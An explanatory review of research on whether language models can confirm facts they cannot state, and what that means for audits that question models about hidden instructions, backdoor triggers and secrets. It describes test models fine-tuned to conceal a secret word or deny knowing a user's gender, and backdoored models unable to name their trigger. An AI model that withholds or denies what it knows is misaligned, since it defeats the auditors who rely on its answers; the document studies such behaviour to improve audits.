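# Whether language models can affirm facts they cannot state, and what this means for audits by questioning

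## What does it mean to affirm a fact without being able to state it?

Developers train a large language model to continue text, using so much writing that the model can answer questions about history, medicine or pop music without looking anything up. Establishing which facts a model has learned is harder than it may seem, because the result depends on how someone asks. A model may confirm a fact put to it, or answer that it knows something, and then fail to state the fact. Anyone who questions a model to find out what it has learned, or what it hides, has to decide how much evidence such a yes provides.

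*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A *verification question* is a yes/no question that names a candidate answer and asks whether it is right, such as "Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" An *existence question*, such as "Do you know which band played its first gig there?", asks whether there is something to report (here, a known answer) without naming it. An *open question*, such as "Which band played its first gig there?", requires the model to produce the name.

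The verification question supplies the answer, "Oasis", so the model only has to answer whether the band and club belong together. The existence question leaves the band out, so the questioner learns from a yes only that the model claims to have an answer. This hardly matters for trivia, because the questioner can look up the band, but it matters a good deal for hidden instructions. The natural question to start with is "Do you have a hidden instruction?", because asking "Is your hidden instruction X?" requires a candidate X.

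The *instance* of a yes is the specific fact, name or example that would make it true. An *unsupported yes* is a yes after which the model fails to give a correct instance, whatever the reason. The open question used to test for one has to go into a fresh conversation, because a model that has just processed "Oasis" in a verification question can repeat it. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) separate the questions this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They ask a trivia question in one context, ask in another whether the model knows the answer, and count how often a yes goes with a wrong answer.

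### Why a yes is easier to produce than a name

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer to a yes/no question can take only one step, with just two likely tokens. A name usually takes several steps, each with the whole vocabulary as candidates. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, suggest that this difference widens the *generation-verification gap*, the gap between how well a model judges candidate answers and how well it produces answers.

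The start of a name matters most because every later token depends on it. A model that begins its answer with "The" can still name the Stone Roses or the Smiths, but it can't easily name Oasis. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave trivia questions to Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and measured its uncertainty, meaning how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Uncertainty was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply afterwards. Uncertainty at that token alone separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer.

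They then supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish it. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, while a random first token lowered accuracy. A corrected error doesn't prove that the model had stored the answer, because some of the gain may come from guessing. For example, a model given the letter "P" for the host city of the 1900 Olympics can guess Paris without having stored the fact.

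Psychologists have long distinguished *recall*, which is producing a fact, from *recognition*, which is picking it out or confirming it when it is shown. In 1966 Roger Brown and David McNeill read out definitions and asked people for the matching word. Some could not produce the word but felt sure they knew it, which is called the tip-of-the-tongue state. They could often report part of the word, such as its first letter. In feeling-of-knowing judgments, which J. T. Hart studied in 1965, people predict that they will recognize an answer they cannot recall, which is close to answering yes to an existence question.

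Research on language models uses this vocabulary only as an analogy. Calderon and colleagues describe functional parallels without claiming that models work as human memory does, and Sok and colleagues make the same reservation. One reason for caution, given by Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) in *Before the Word*, is that some theories of speech include a separate stage at which the speaker retrieves the form of a word, and a language model has no such stage. Also, a person with a word on the tip of the tongue is reporting a feeling, while a model's "yes" is another token. Whether that token reflects anything about what the model has stored has to be tested by experiment.

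### Five explanations of an unsupported yes

The comparison with humans suggests *failed recall* as the explanation. The fact is in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but the model doesn't produce it when asked the open question. An *encoded fact* is one that the parameters hold according to some stated test, such as whether the model can complete the sentence from which it probably learned the fact. The test has to be stated because nobody can look up a fact directly in the parameters.

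An *answering bias* is a tendency to say yes, or no, regardless of what the question asks. In people, survey researchers call the tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer puts forward acquiescence. They detect it by rewording the question. If "Is this clause valid?" and "Is this clause void?" both get a yes, the answers reflect the form of the question rather than its content. The bias can also run towards no. Braun (2025) found in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that five models leaned towards "no" in English. An answering bias can also look like self-knowledge. Park and colleagues point out that if a model gets 90% of its answers right and claims to know every answer, its claims will be right 90% of the time, even though they use no information about the particular question.

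In *withholding*, the model could state the fact, but training or instructions lead it to conceal it. Researchers deliberately produce such models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples chosen to change its behaviour. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, fine-tuned one model to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They fine-tuned another to answer as if the user were a woman (or, in a second version, a man) and to deny knowing the user's gender. Each is a *test model with a planted secret*, so the researchers know the truth and can score an audit against it. Withholding will often show up as a flat denial, but the hint-giving model comes close to a pure unsupported yes, because everything it writes presupposes a word it never states.

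A model has *partial knowledge* when it has the information that something exists but not which thing it is. For example, a model altered to misbehave at a trigger phrase might be able to report the alteration but not name the phrase. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could name the trigger. They fine-tuned two models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, then explained to each what a trigger is and asked it to propose its own. Both models scored zero for overlap with the true phrase, however many guesses the test allowed. This case is close to failed recall, because the parameters must hold the trigger in some form for it to work.

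Finally, a model may make an *empty claim*, saying that it knows something it does not. It answers yes because the question resembles ones it can answer, most obviously when the question mentions someone famous. In the experiments of *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), the stated confidence of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick followed the fame of the person or thing in the question more closely than it followed whether the model had the fact right. Claude's stated confidence followed both about equally. Unlike an answering bias, which depends on the yes/no form of the question, an empty claim depends on the topic. The obvious control is to ask about something the model cannot know. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a set of such questions, including some about invented entities and some about events after the model's training data end.

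If a model answers yes but gives no instance, an auditor can rephrase the question, let the model reason at length before it answers, or offer candidate answers. The explanations for the missing instance suggest different results from these methods.

| Explanation | After rephrasing | With reasoning allowed | With candidates offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed recall | Little change from new wording alone; more if the question restores the context in which the model learned the fact | More correct instances | Picks the right candidate well above chance and rejects wrong ones |
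| Answering bias | The yes survives even when the question is turned round so that yes means the opposite | No more correct instances | Says yes to wrong candidates as readily as to the right one |
| Withholding | Direct rewordings meet the same concealment; a format that the training did not cover may bring the fact out | Little or no change in what the model reveals | Avoids or denies the right candidate, perhaps more often than chance would allow |
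| Partial knowledge | The yes stays and the instance stays missing | Perhaps the right kind of thing, not the thing itself | Rejects candidates of the wrong kind; near chance among those of the right kind |
| Empty claim | The yes comes and goes with familiar names; the wrong instances vary | Longer justifications, still wrong | Near chance, with a yes for invented items too |

Most of these entries follow from the definitions, and experiments support only some of them. Rephrasing looks like the weakest of the three tests. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in how models did on questions worded close to the source text and on freer versions, although it mattered whether a question followed the direction of the original sentence or reversed it. A model that fails on five paraphrases may therefore still know the fact but be unable to recall it. Repeating the same question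 does not settle the matter either. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports answers that a model knew, by the researchers' measure, but did not produce once in 1,000 attempts.

Letting the model reason separates the explanations better. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered a much larger share of the facts a model had encoded but failed to recall than of the facts it had not encoded. Against concealment it did little, and turning it on made no significant difference to honesty in the two censored models of *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026). If reasoning does not bring out a fact, that result fits every row of the table except failed recall, though failed recall remains possible for any particular fact.

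Offering candidates is the most informative step, provided that the wrong candidates are plausible and the right answer is on the list. Davidson and colleagues note that it is much easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". With a real secret, the auditor doesn't know the right answer and so may fail to include it. The explanations can also occur together. A model that tends to say yes may also have encoded the fact, in which case its yes is true but worthless as evidence.

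### Audits by questioning and their two errors

An *audit by questioning* infers what a model knows, does or hides from its answers to prompts. Many auditors have little else to work with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs to a system and analyse its outputs, from white-box access, which also covers the model's weights (its parameters), architecture and activations. Outside parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes a similar distinction between external researchers who query a deployed system and internal teams who may see everything. Models with published weights are an exception, because anyone with the hardware can inspect them.

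Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers while it processes a text. They change with every input, while the parameters stay the same. An auditor with access to the activations can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads information from them, such as whether a statement is true. A probe can detect a fact that never reaches the output, which makes it attractive when a model fails to answer or conceals the answer. But a trained probe can also detect information that the model does not use, as Cárdenas Piepereit notes, drawing on earlier work on probing. Finding "Oasis" in the activations therefore does not show that the model could have used it to answer.

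An auditor who has only a model's answers can make two kinds of error. A *missed fact* occurs when the auditor concludes that the model lacks a fact because it did not state it. This can happen when the model fails to recall the fact or withholds it. A *false finding* occurs when the auditor concludes from a yes that the model has a fact, a trigger or a secret that it does not have. Answering biases and empty claims produce this error. Partial knowledge can lead to either error. An auditor who discards a yes because the model gave no instance loses a true lead. If the auditor instead presses for an instance and writes down the model's guess, the record will contain something false.

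Trusting the models that Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* would have led to both errors. People who test language models as financial forecasters on past data need to be sure that the model does not already know the outcome, and one way to check is to ask it. Qian and colleagues collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as inflation in a given month. They asked for each value as a multiple-choice question, and in a separate prompt had the model choose a value and state whether it knew the answer or was guessing. GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts. To measure what it knew, they removed the facts that could be answered by repeating the previous month's figure. On the remaining 1,340, GPT-5 picked the right value 76% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. For the period its knowledge covered, it was right on 75% of the facts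 it had claimed not to know.

Those right answers show recognition, since the true value was always among the options, and GPT-5 might have done worse on open questions. Recognition is still enough to compromise a forecasting test, because it means the outcome has leaked into the test. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021, but it claimed to know facts from as late as early 2023. An auditor who relied on the models' own reports would have classed as unknown many facts that GPT-5 could pick out, and would have credited Llama with well over a year of economic history that it could not tell from the wrong options.

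## How is the gap measured, and how much is a yes worth?

Qian and colleagues could catch the false claims because they had two results for every fact. Measuring the gap between confirming a fact and stating it takes more questions. In the Oasis example, a tester first asks the open question and records whether the model names Oasis, names another band or declines to answer. The tester then uses fresh conversations to ask one verification question about Oasis and another about a plausible wrong band, such as the Stone Roses.

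Refusals need a separate count because models refuse open questions more often than verification questions. Davidson and colleagues asked six models from Google and OpenAI about stock index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Four of the six declined some open questions, but none declined a verification question. A model that declines whenever it is unsure will seem to recall less than an equally well-informed model that guesses, because some guesses will be right.

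Each answer is a random draw, so the tester asks each question several times. Twenty answers, for example, give an estimate of how likely the model is to say yes. The tester also rewords each verification question to check for an answering bias. At least one version should reverse the meaning, so that the correct answer for a true statement is no. In their training experiments, Davidson and colleagues asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

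Finally, the tester asks the existence question and, if the model says yes, asks "Which band?" This follow-up can stay in the same conversation because the existence question does not reveal the band's name.

### Why the false statements matter

A model that says yes to everything accepts every true statement, so a tester can't interpret a model's score on true statements without knowing how often it accepts false ones. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same on true statements, each accepting 82% on average across three subjects. But GPT 5.4 also accepted 36% of the false statements, compared with 17% for Gemini.

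How often models accept false statements depends on how the tester makes them up. Davidson and colleagues shifted the stock index by up to 2%, changed basketball scores by one to ten points and altered two of the five main lottery numbers. Rejecting a score that is off by ten points takes less knowledge than rejecting one that is off by one. The researchers measured this kind of effect with the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly American song chart, by asking whether a given song held a given rank in a given week. Some false statements used a random song from the top ten, and others used the song that held the same rank in a nearby week. Models wrongly accepted the songs from nearby weeks more often, most of all when the song was only one week out of place.

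A model therefore has a separate false-acceptance rate for each way of choosing wrong answers. The useful rate for an audit is the one measured on wrong answers that the auditor might otherwise believe.

Davidson and colleagues turn these rates into scores. *Generation utility* is the average probability that a model gives the correct answer *y\** to an open question *q*:

$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\,[\,P(y^* \mid q)\,]$$

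*Verification utility* is the average probability of a correct verdict. It depends on α, the share of proposed answers that are false, with ỹ standing for a false answer:

$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\,[\,(1-\alpha)\,P(\text{yes} \mid q, y^*) + \alpha\,P(\text{no} \mid q, \tilde{y})\,]$$

If only one proposed answer in ten is false, a model can be right 90% of the time by always saying yes. The corrected score subtracts what a model would get by always giving the likelier verdict:

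$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

GPT 5.4's results on basketball games from around 2013 show how the corrected score depends on the mix of questions, even when the model stays the same. The model recalled 50% of the final scores. When shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and 12% of the false ones. If half of the proposed scores are false, *U*<sub>V</sub> is 0.84 (the average of 0.80 and 0.88) and the corrected score is 0.34. If only one in ten is false, *U*<sub>V</sub> is 0.81 and the corrected score is −0.09, so a user would make fewer mistakes by accepting every proposed score without asking the model.

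### Consistency and correlation

Researchers first studied the gap as a failure of consistency. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, began with a version of ChatGPT that answered "15" when asked for 7+8 and then called "7+8=15" false. They had a model produce an answer (as generator) and then judge it (as validator). A model that always said "correct" would score 100% if they only counted how often it approved its own answers. So on some tasks they asked at random for either a right or a deliberately wrong answer, which meant the consistent verdict was sometimes "false". On others they showed two options in random order. With these changes, a model that always gives the same verdict scores only about 50%.

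On this measure, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time overall, with 95% on trivia and close to chance on some newer tasks. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the problem that Li and colleagues avoided still affects any test built only on true statements. Their measure doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a model that gives the wrong birth name for an actor and then confirms it counts as consistent. The measure also covers only answers that the generator produced, so it misses facts that the model can confirm but never produce.

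Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, removed that restriction by scoring candidate answers whether or not the model would produce them. For each candidate they computed two log-odds, one from the verification question and one from the open question:

$$l_V = \log\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} \qquad\qquad l_G = \log\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}$$

Here *A* is the first token of the candidate. They then correlated the two values across all questions and candidates. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the correlation was 0.76 on questions about categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal. Much of this correlation came from the difference between right and wrong candidates, since it fell to 0.55 among the right ones alone and 0.45 among the wrong ones alone. On trivia, where they had only right answers to test, the correlation was 0.19.

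Correlation has an advantage over counting verdicts because it doesn't change if a model leans towards yes by the same amount on every question, which only adds a constant to *l*<sub>V</sub>. But the measure needs token probabilities, which an auditor who sees only text doesn't have, and it can rise while knowledge gets worse. Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B to rank candidates the same way in both roles. Its correlation on trivia rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the right answers ranked much lower among likely first tokens, and their mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the answer's position) fell from 0.53 to 0.10.

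Some of the same researchers describe another problem with the measure in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A model asked for an example of a noble gas will say helium much more often than oganesson, although it should accept both. A low correlation may therefore reflect only that some right answers are rarer words than others. Their correction takes the log-probability of an answer when the prompt asks for a correct one and subtracts its log-probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. How common the word is affects both terms, so most of that effect cancels out.

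The utilities are the better starting point for measuring what a model can and cannot state, because they score answers against the truth. They work best on questions with a single right answer. If a question asks for a noble gas, there are seven right answers, so not saying "oganesson" doesn't mean the model failed to recall it.

### Separating knowledge from a lean towards yes or no

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present, treats a yes as the result of two things. One is *sensitivity*, how well the judge distinguishes true from false. The other is the *criterion*, how much evidence the judge requires before saying yes. Let *t* be the rate at which a model accepts true statements and *f* the rate at which it accepts false ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

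$$d' = z(t) - z(f) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(t) + z(f)\,]$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A model that accepts true and false statements equally often has a sensitivity *d′* of zero, however often it says yes. A positive *c* means the model leans towards answering no. For GPT 5.4 on the basketball scores, *d′* is about 2.0 and *c* about 0.17, so the model distinguishes true scores from false ones well and leans slightly towards no.

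A rate of 0 or 1 would make *z* infinite. To avoid this, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to each count of yeses and 1 to each total. A model that accepts none of 50 false statements then gets a rate of about 1% instead of 0.

When a change to the prompt or the model leads the model to accept more false statements, the rate for true statements helps to show why. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) uses the rule that a loss of sensitivity tends to lower *t* and raise *f*, whereas a bias tends to raise both. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium, the share of true statements it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, and the share of false statements rose from 46% to 57%. By the formulas above, its sensitivity improved from about 0.7 to 1.2,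 but its criterion also moved well towards yes, so the rise in accepted true statements was not all a gain in recognition.

Braun tested for answering bias by changing the form of the question. Five models read texts, mostly legal clauses, and chose between two labels such as "valid" and "void". They then answered the same question in yes/no forms, which asked "is it valid", "do you agree", "don't you agree" and "do you disagree". Braun compared 37,975 question variations across nine tasks in English, German and Polish. In English, GPT-4o chose the second label 1,265 times out of 3,394 but answered no to the plain yes/no version 2,145 times. All five models shifted toward no, by between 31% and 203%. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

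Braun concludes that the models lean towards the word "no", even when it signals agreement. The disagreement questions support this less strongly than he suggests. In that version, answering "no" means choosing the first label. GPT-4o had originally chosen that label 2,129 times but answered "no" only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than they had originally chosen the first label. These counts fit a lean against the first label, whichever word expresses it, better than a lean towards "no". Some of the shift could also come from the two-label question, which always listed that label first. Braun notes that all the texts were legal and that he tested only one prompt per version.

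An auditor also cannot assume that models in general tend to answer no. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably" and "must". A typical prompt states that someone must be at a party and asks whether it is true that they will probably be there. They measure bias as accuracy on questions where yes is right minus accuracy on questions where no is right, or *t* + *f* − 1 in the notation above. It ranged from +0.84, for a model that says yes to nearly everything, to −0.66.

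The direction of the bias varied even within a single family of models. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the bias was +0.84 for the smallest, −0.57 for the 4-billion-parameter model, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. Claude Opus 4.7 was biased towards no (−0.25) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly towards yes (+0.10). An auditor therefore can't measure one model's bias and use it to correct another's results.

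A bias of zero doesn't show competence either, because answering by coin toss also produces no bias. Hasan and colleagues therefore also report the lower of the two accuracies, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. The researchers turned reasoning off or down where they could, and their questions test logic rather than stored facts, so the biases may differ in size on questions about facts.

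Their results also suggest that a reversed question should use "incorrect" or "false" rather than "not correct". Across five positive wordings, such as "Is it true that" and "Does it follow that", average accuracy varied by only about four points. But when they replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid", Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, and its share of yeses rose from 24% to 85%. This may be because people often use "Is it not correct that...?" to ask for agreement.

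Asking for a confidence rating as well as a yes or no can recover information that a model's strong bias toward one answer hides. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages. None identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI-written. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings tended to separate the two kinds of message. Given a random message of each kind, its ratings put them in the right order 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings did so only 20% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. Bias can't explain that below-chance result, because it shifts all the judgments together without changing their order.

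### What a yes is worth

Suppose an auditor has 100 candidate trigger phrases, knows that exactly one is right, and has no reason to prefer any of them. The auditor asks the model about each one. If the model accepts 80% of true statements and 12% of false ones, as GPT 5.4 did with the basketball scores, the auditor can expect about 12 yeses from the 99 wrong phrases and has an 80% chance of a yes from the right one. Any particular yes then has about a 6% chance of being correct.

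The general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is that a yes multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\text{odds after a yes} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

Here a yes multiplies the odds by *t* / *f*, which is 0.80 / 0.12, or about 6.7. A prior probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which a yes raises to 6.7 to 99, or about 6%. A no multiplies the odds by (1 − *t*) / (1 − *f*), or about 0.23.

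| Probability before asking | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 43% | 2% |
| 50% | 87% | 19% |
| 90% | 98% | 67% |

The bottom row is the case where the corrected utility was negative. Even after a no, the proposed answer is more likely right than wrong, so a model that always says yes makes fewer errors. The no is still informative because it lowers the probability from 90% to 67%. The ratio is more useful to an auditor who wants evidence about one claim, and the utility is more useful to a user who wants the fewest wrong verdicts.

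Davidson and colleagues give margins of error of six points for the 80% and five points for the 12%. Within those margins, the ratio could be anywhere from 4.4 to 12, so a yes would raise a candidate's probability from 1% to between 4% and 11%. Even a perfect record on false statements would not make a yes conclusive. If a model rejects all 50 false statements in a test, its true rate of accepting them could still be about 6%. With *t* at 80%, a yes would then raise a 1% prior to only 12%.

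The two rates must also come from a situation like the audit itself. Laubrock found that stating in the prompt how common AI-written texts were changed the models' answers. Base models, which lack the later training that makes an assistant, adjusted less than the stated figure warranted, and most of the finished models adjusted more. A model's answer may also depend on a guess about how the test was put together. When Davidson and colleagues asked about lottery numbers from 2002, one reply accepted the numbers on the grounds that such prompts usually match the official records, while another treated the question as probably a made-up test. Rates from a trivia quiz may therefore be wrong for an interview about hidden behaviour. If a model has been trained to deny its secret, *t* could even fall below *f*, and a yes would then be evidence against the candidate.

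For an existence question, *f* is how often the model says yes when there is nothing to report. The tester can measure it by asking about invented bands. In experiments that insert concepts into a model's activations, the tester can measure it by including trials with no insertion.

### Why asking again adds little

If the model's errors were independent, asking again would be a very good remedy for weak evidence. The auditor with 100 candidates would ask a second time about those that got a yes, then a third time about those that got two. A candidate with three yeses would have a 75% chance of being right, because a wrong candidate would have only a 12% chance of getting a yes each time.

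In practice, a model often wrongly accepts a phrase for a lasting reason, such as the phrase's resemblance to something in its training data. Suppose that the model always accepts 10% of wrong phrases, and that the other 2 points of its 12% error rate come from chance. Suppose also that it always accepts 78% of right phrases, and that chance brings the total to 80%. Repeating the question removes only the phrases accepted by chance. About 10 wrong phrases remain however often the auditor asks, and the probability that a remaining candidate is right levels off at about 7%, barely above the 6% after one question.

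Rewording a question helps against errors caused by its form, but it helps less against a false association with the topic, because every version contains the same names. Asking a second model is not an independent check either. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash and found that both accepted the same false basketball score in 17% of cases, more than twice the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. For the stock index, both models accepted the same false values at more than three times the expected rate.

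Comparing candidate answers is more useful than asking about one, provided the right answer is among them. Davidson and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who disagree about a 2013 basketball score, with Alice being right. The model would accept only Alice's score 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases. When it accepts exactly one score, that score is therefore right about 97% of the time, compared with 87% for a single yes about a score that was equally likely to be right or wrong. These figures come from multiplying the model's separate rates for the two questions, which assumes that its errors on them are unrelated.

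### The rate of unsupported yeses

The *rate of unsupported yeses* is the share of a model's yeses after which it fails to give a correct instance. To calculate it, the tester needs both answers for each fact, because the averages only give a range. GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of the true basketball scores and recalled 50%. If it accepted every score it could recall, 30 of every 80 yeses were unsupported, or 38%. If it accepted as few of the scores it could recall as the averages allow, the rate was 63%.

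Even if we measure the rate exactly, we can't tell from it what caused it. Imagine two models that each answer 100 existence questions. Model A has encoded 75 of the facts, says yes to exactly those 75 and can recall 45 of them. Model B has encoded 60, can recall all 60 and says yes to all 100 questions. Both models have a rate of 40%, because they cannot recall the fact behind 30 of Model A's 75 yeses and 40 of Model B's 100. Model A's 30 are facts it has encoded but cannot state, whereas Model B can state every fact it has encoded and gives the other 40 yeses only because it says yes to everything.

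Further questions can tell the two models apart. When asked about invented bands, Model A says no and Model B says yes. The tester can also offer four candidate answers for each unsupported yes. Model A can then pick the right answer in all 30 cases if it recognizes what it has encoded, while Model B gets about 10 of its 40 right by chance.

For verification questions, the rate of accepting false statements allows a rough estimate without those extra questions. The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model either recognizes a true statement or accepts it as often as it accepts a false one. If the model accepts a share *t* of true statements and *f* of false ones, the share of true statements it recognizes is (*t* − *f*) / (1 − *f*), which is 77% for the basketball scores. GPT 5.4 recalled only 50% of the scores, so it recognized at least 27% without recalling them, and a tendency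 to say yes cannot explain that. Partial knowledge could explain some of it, because the false scores were off by up to ten points and a model with only a rough idea of the result could reject many of them. Testing with false scores that are off by one point would show how much of the 27% depends on knowing the exact score.

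## How often do models hold facts they cannot produce?

The basketball result covers one narrow subject, and the 27% depends on a correction for guessing. Two larger studies compare what models have encoded with what they can produce. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including large commercial ones, on facts from Wikipedia. *Inside-Out*, by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, examined the activations of three small open models. The two studies used different tests for whether a model holds a fact, and their figures depend heavily on the test used.

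### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each of its 2,150 facts connects an item that comes early in the text with one that comes later. For example, the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, and the article names the band before Paterson. A *direct question* asks for the later item (who was the bassist?), and a *reverse question* asks for the earlier one (which band did Paterson form with the former members of Friends Again?).

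Each fact has ten tasks. Two test whether the model has encoded it. In one, the model continues the article from the point just before Paterson's name. In the other, it reads the same text and answers a question about the bassist. Four more test recall without the article, using two wordings of the direct question and two of the reverse question. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those questions, with plausible wrong options such as James Grant, the band's singer.

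Every model answered each question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade for a question *q* is the share of correct answers, leaving out those that were too vague to judge or made no attempt:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect}}$$

A model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks with the article text, and as known if it passes all four recall questions. They always tested encoding with reasoning turned off, to make it harder for the model to work out the answer from other facts. They tested recall with reasoning off and on, which gives five *knowledge profiles*:

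| Profile | What the model does | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Fails both encoding tasks and does not know the fact | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Recall failure | Has encoded the fact but does not know it, even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Direct recall | Has encoded the fact and knows it without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with reasoning | Has encoded the fact but knows it only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
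| Inference without encoding | Fails both encoding tasks but knows the fact with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%. Without reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11% and 12%, though these figures are slightly too low because they leave out facts that a model knew without reasoning but missed with it. Other strong models did worse. GPT-5.2, for example, had encoded 92% of the facts and failed to recall 18% even with reasoning.

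Faulty questions explain few of these failures. Calderon and colleagues checked by hand the 237 facts for which four leading models all failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty. They also checked 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong and found only three faulty ones.

Calderon and colleagues' conclusion that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better is less secure. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model can only have a recall failure on a fact it has encoded, and the 27-billion-parameter model had encoded five times as many facts as the 1-billion-parameter model. As a share of encoded facts, recall failures fell from about 90% to 41%.

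### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four of the others. This difference in scoring can by itself produce a large gap between the share of facts encoded and the share known. A hypothetical model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks would have encoded 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and would know 66% of them (0.9⁴). These figures are close to those for GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, even though the hypothetical model answers equally well with and without the article.

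Real results on the same fact are related, so the example exaggerates the effect. GPT-5's results for each direction give a better idea of how large it is. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed at least one direct wording for 17% of the facts it had encoded and at least one reverse wording for 26%. It failed at least one of the four questions for about 35%, so it failed at least one wording in each direction for only about 8%.

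The 17% is the fairest of these figures, because the direct questions ask for the same name as the encoding tasks. But it still compares passing both of two questions with passing one of two. A cleaner test would ask the same question with and without the article text before it.

The encoding figures could also be too high if models can guess answers from the article text. Two results suggest that guessing is not the main explanation. When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, so that every gradable answer had to be right, the strongest models had still encoded nearly all the facts. The smallest Gemma model was given the same texts but passed an encoding task for only 14% of the facts, so the texts do not simply reveal the answers. However, a stronger model may be better at guessing from them.

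### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues used page views as a rough measure of how well known a fact is, and compared the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63% of the rare facts it had encoded and 85% of the popular ones. They conclude that models store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them.

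The definitions affect this comparison too. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, which is easy enough to hide differences between groups. It counts as known only if the model passes four out of four, which magnifies them. If a model passed each task independently with a probability of 93% for popular facts and 77% for rare ones, it would have encoded 99.5% and 95% of them, almost exactly the observed figures. It would know 75% and 35%, a wider gap than the real one. The small gap in encoding and the large gap in recall therefore do not show that rarity harms recall more than storage. Still, Gemini-3-Pro could complete the article for many rare facts that it could not reliably state when asked.

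### Reverse questions

Twelve of the 13 models recalled less when asked reverse questions than when asked direct ones. Earlier researchers named this the *reversal curse*. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?" One explanation is that the model learned the connection in only one direction.

The multiple-choice results seem to contradict that. Reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about as hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models do connect the two items in both directions but have trouble recalling the connection.

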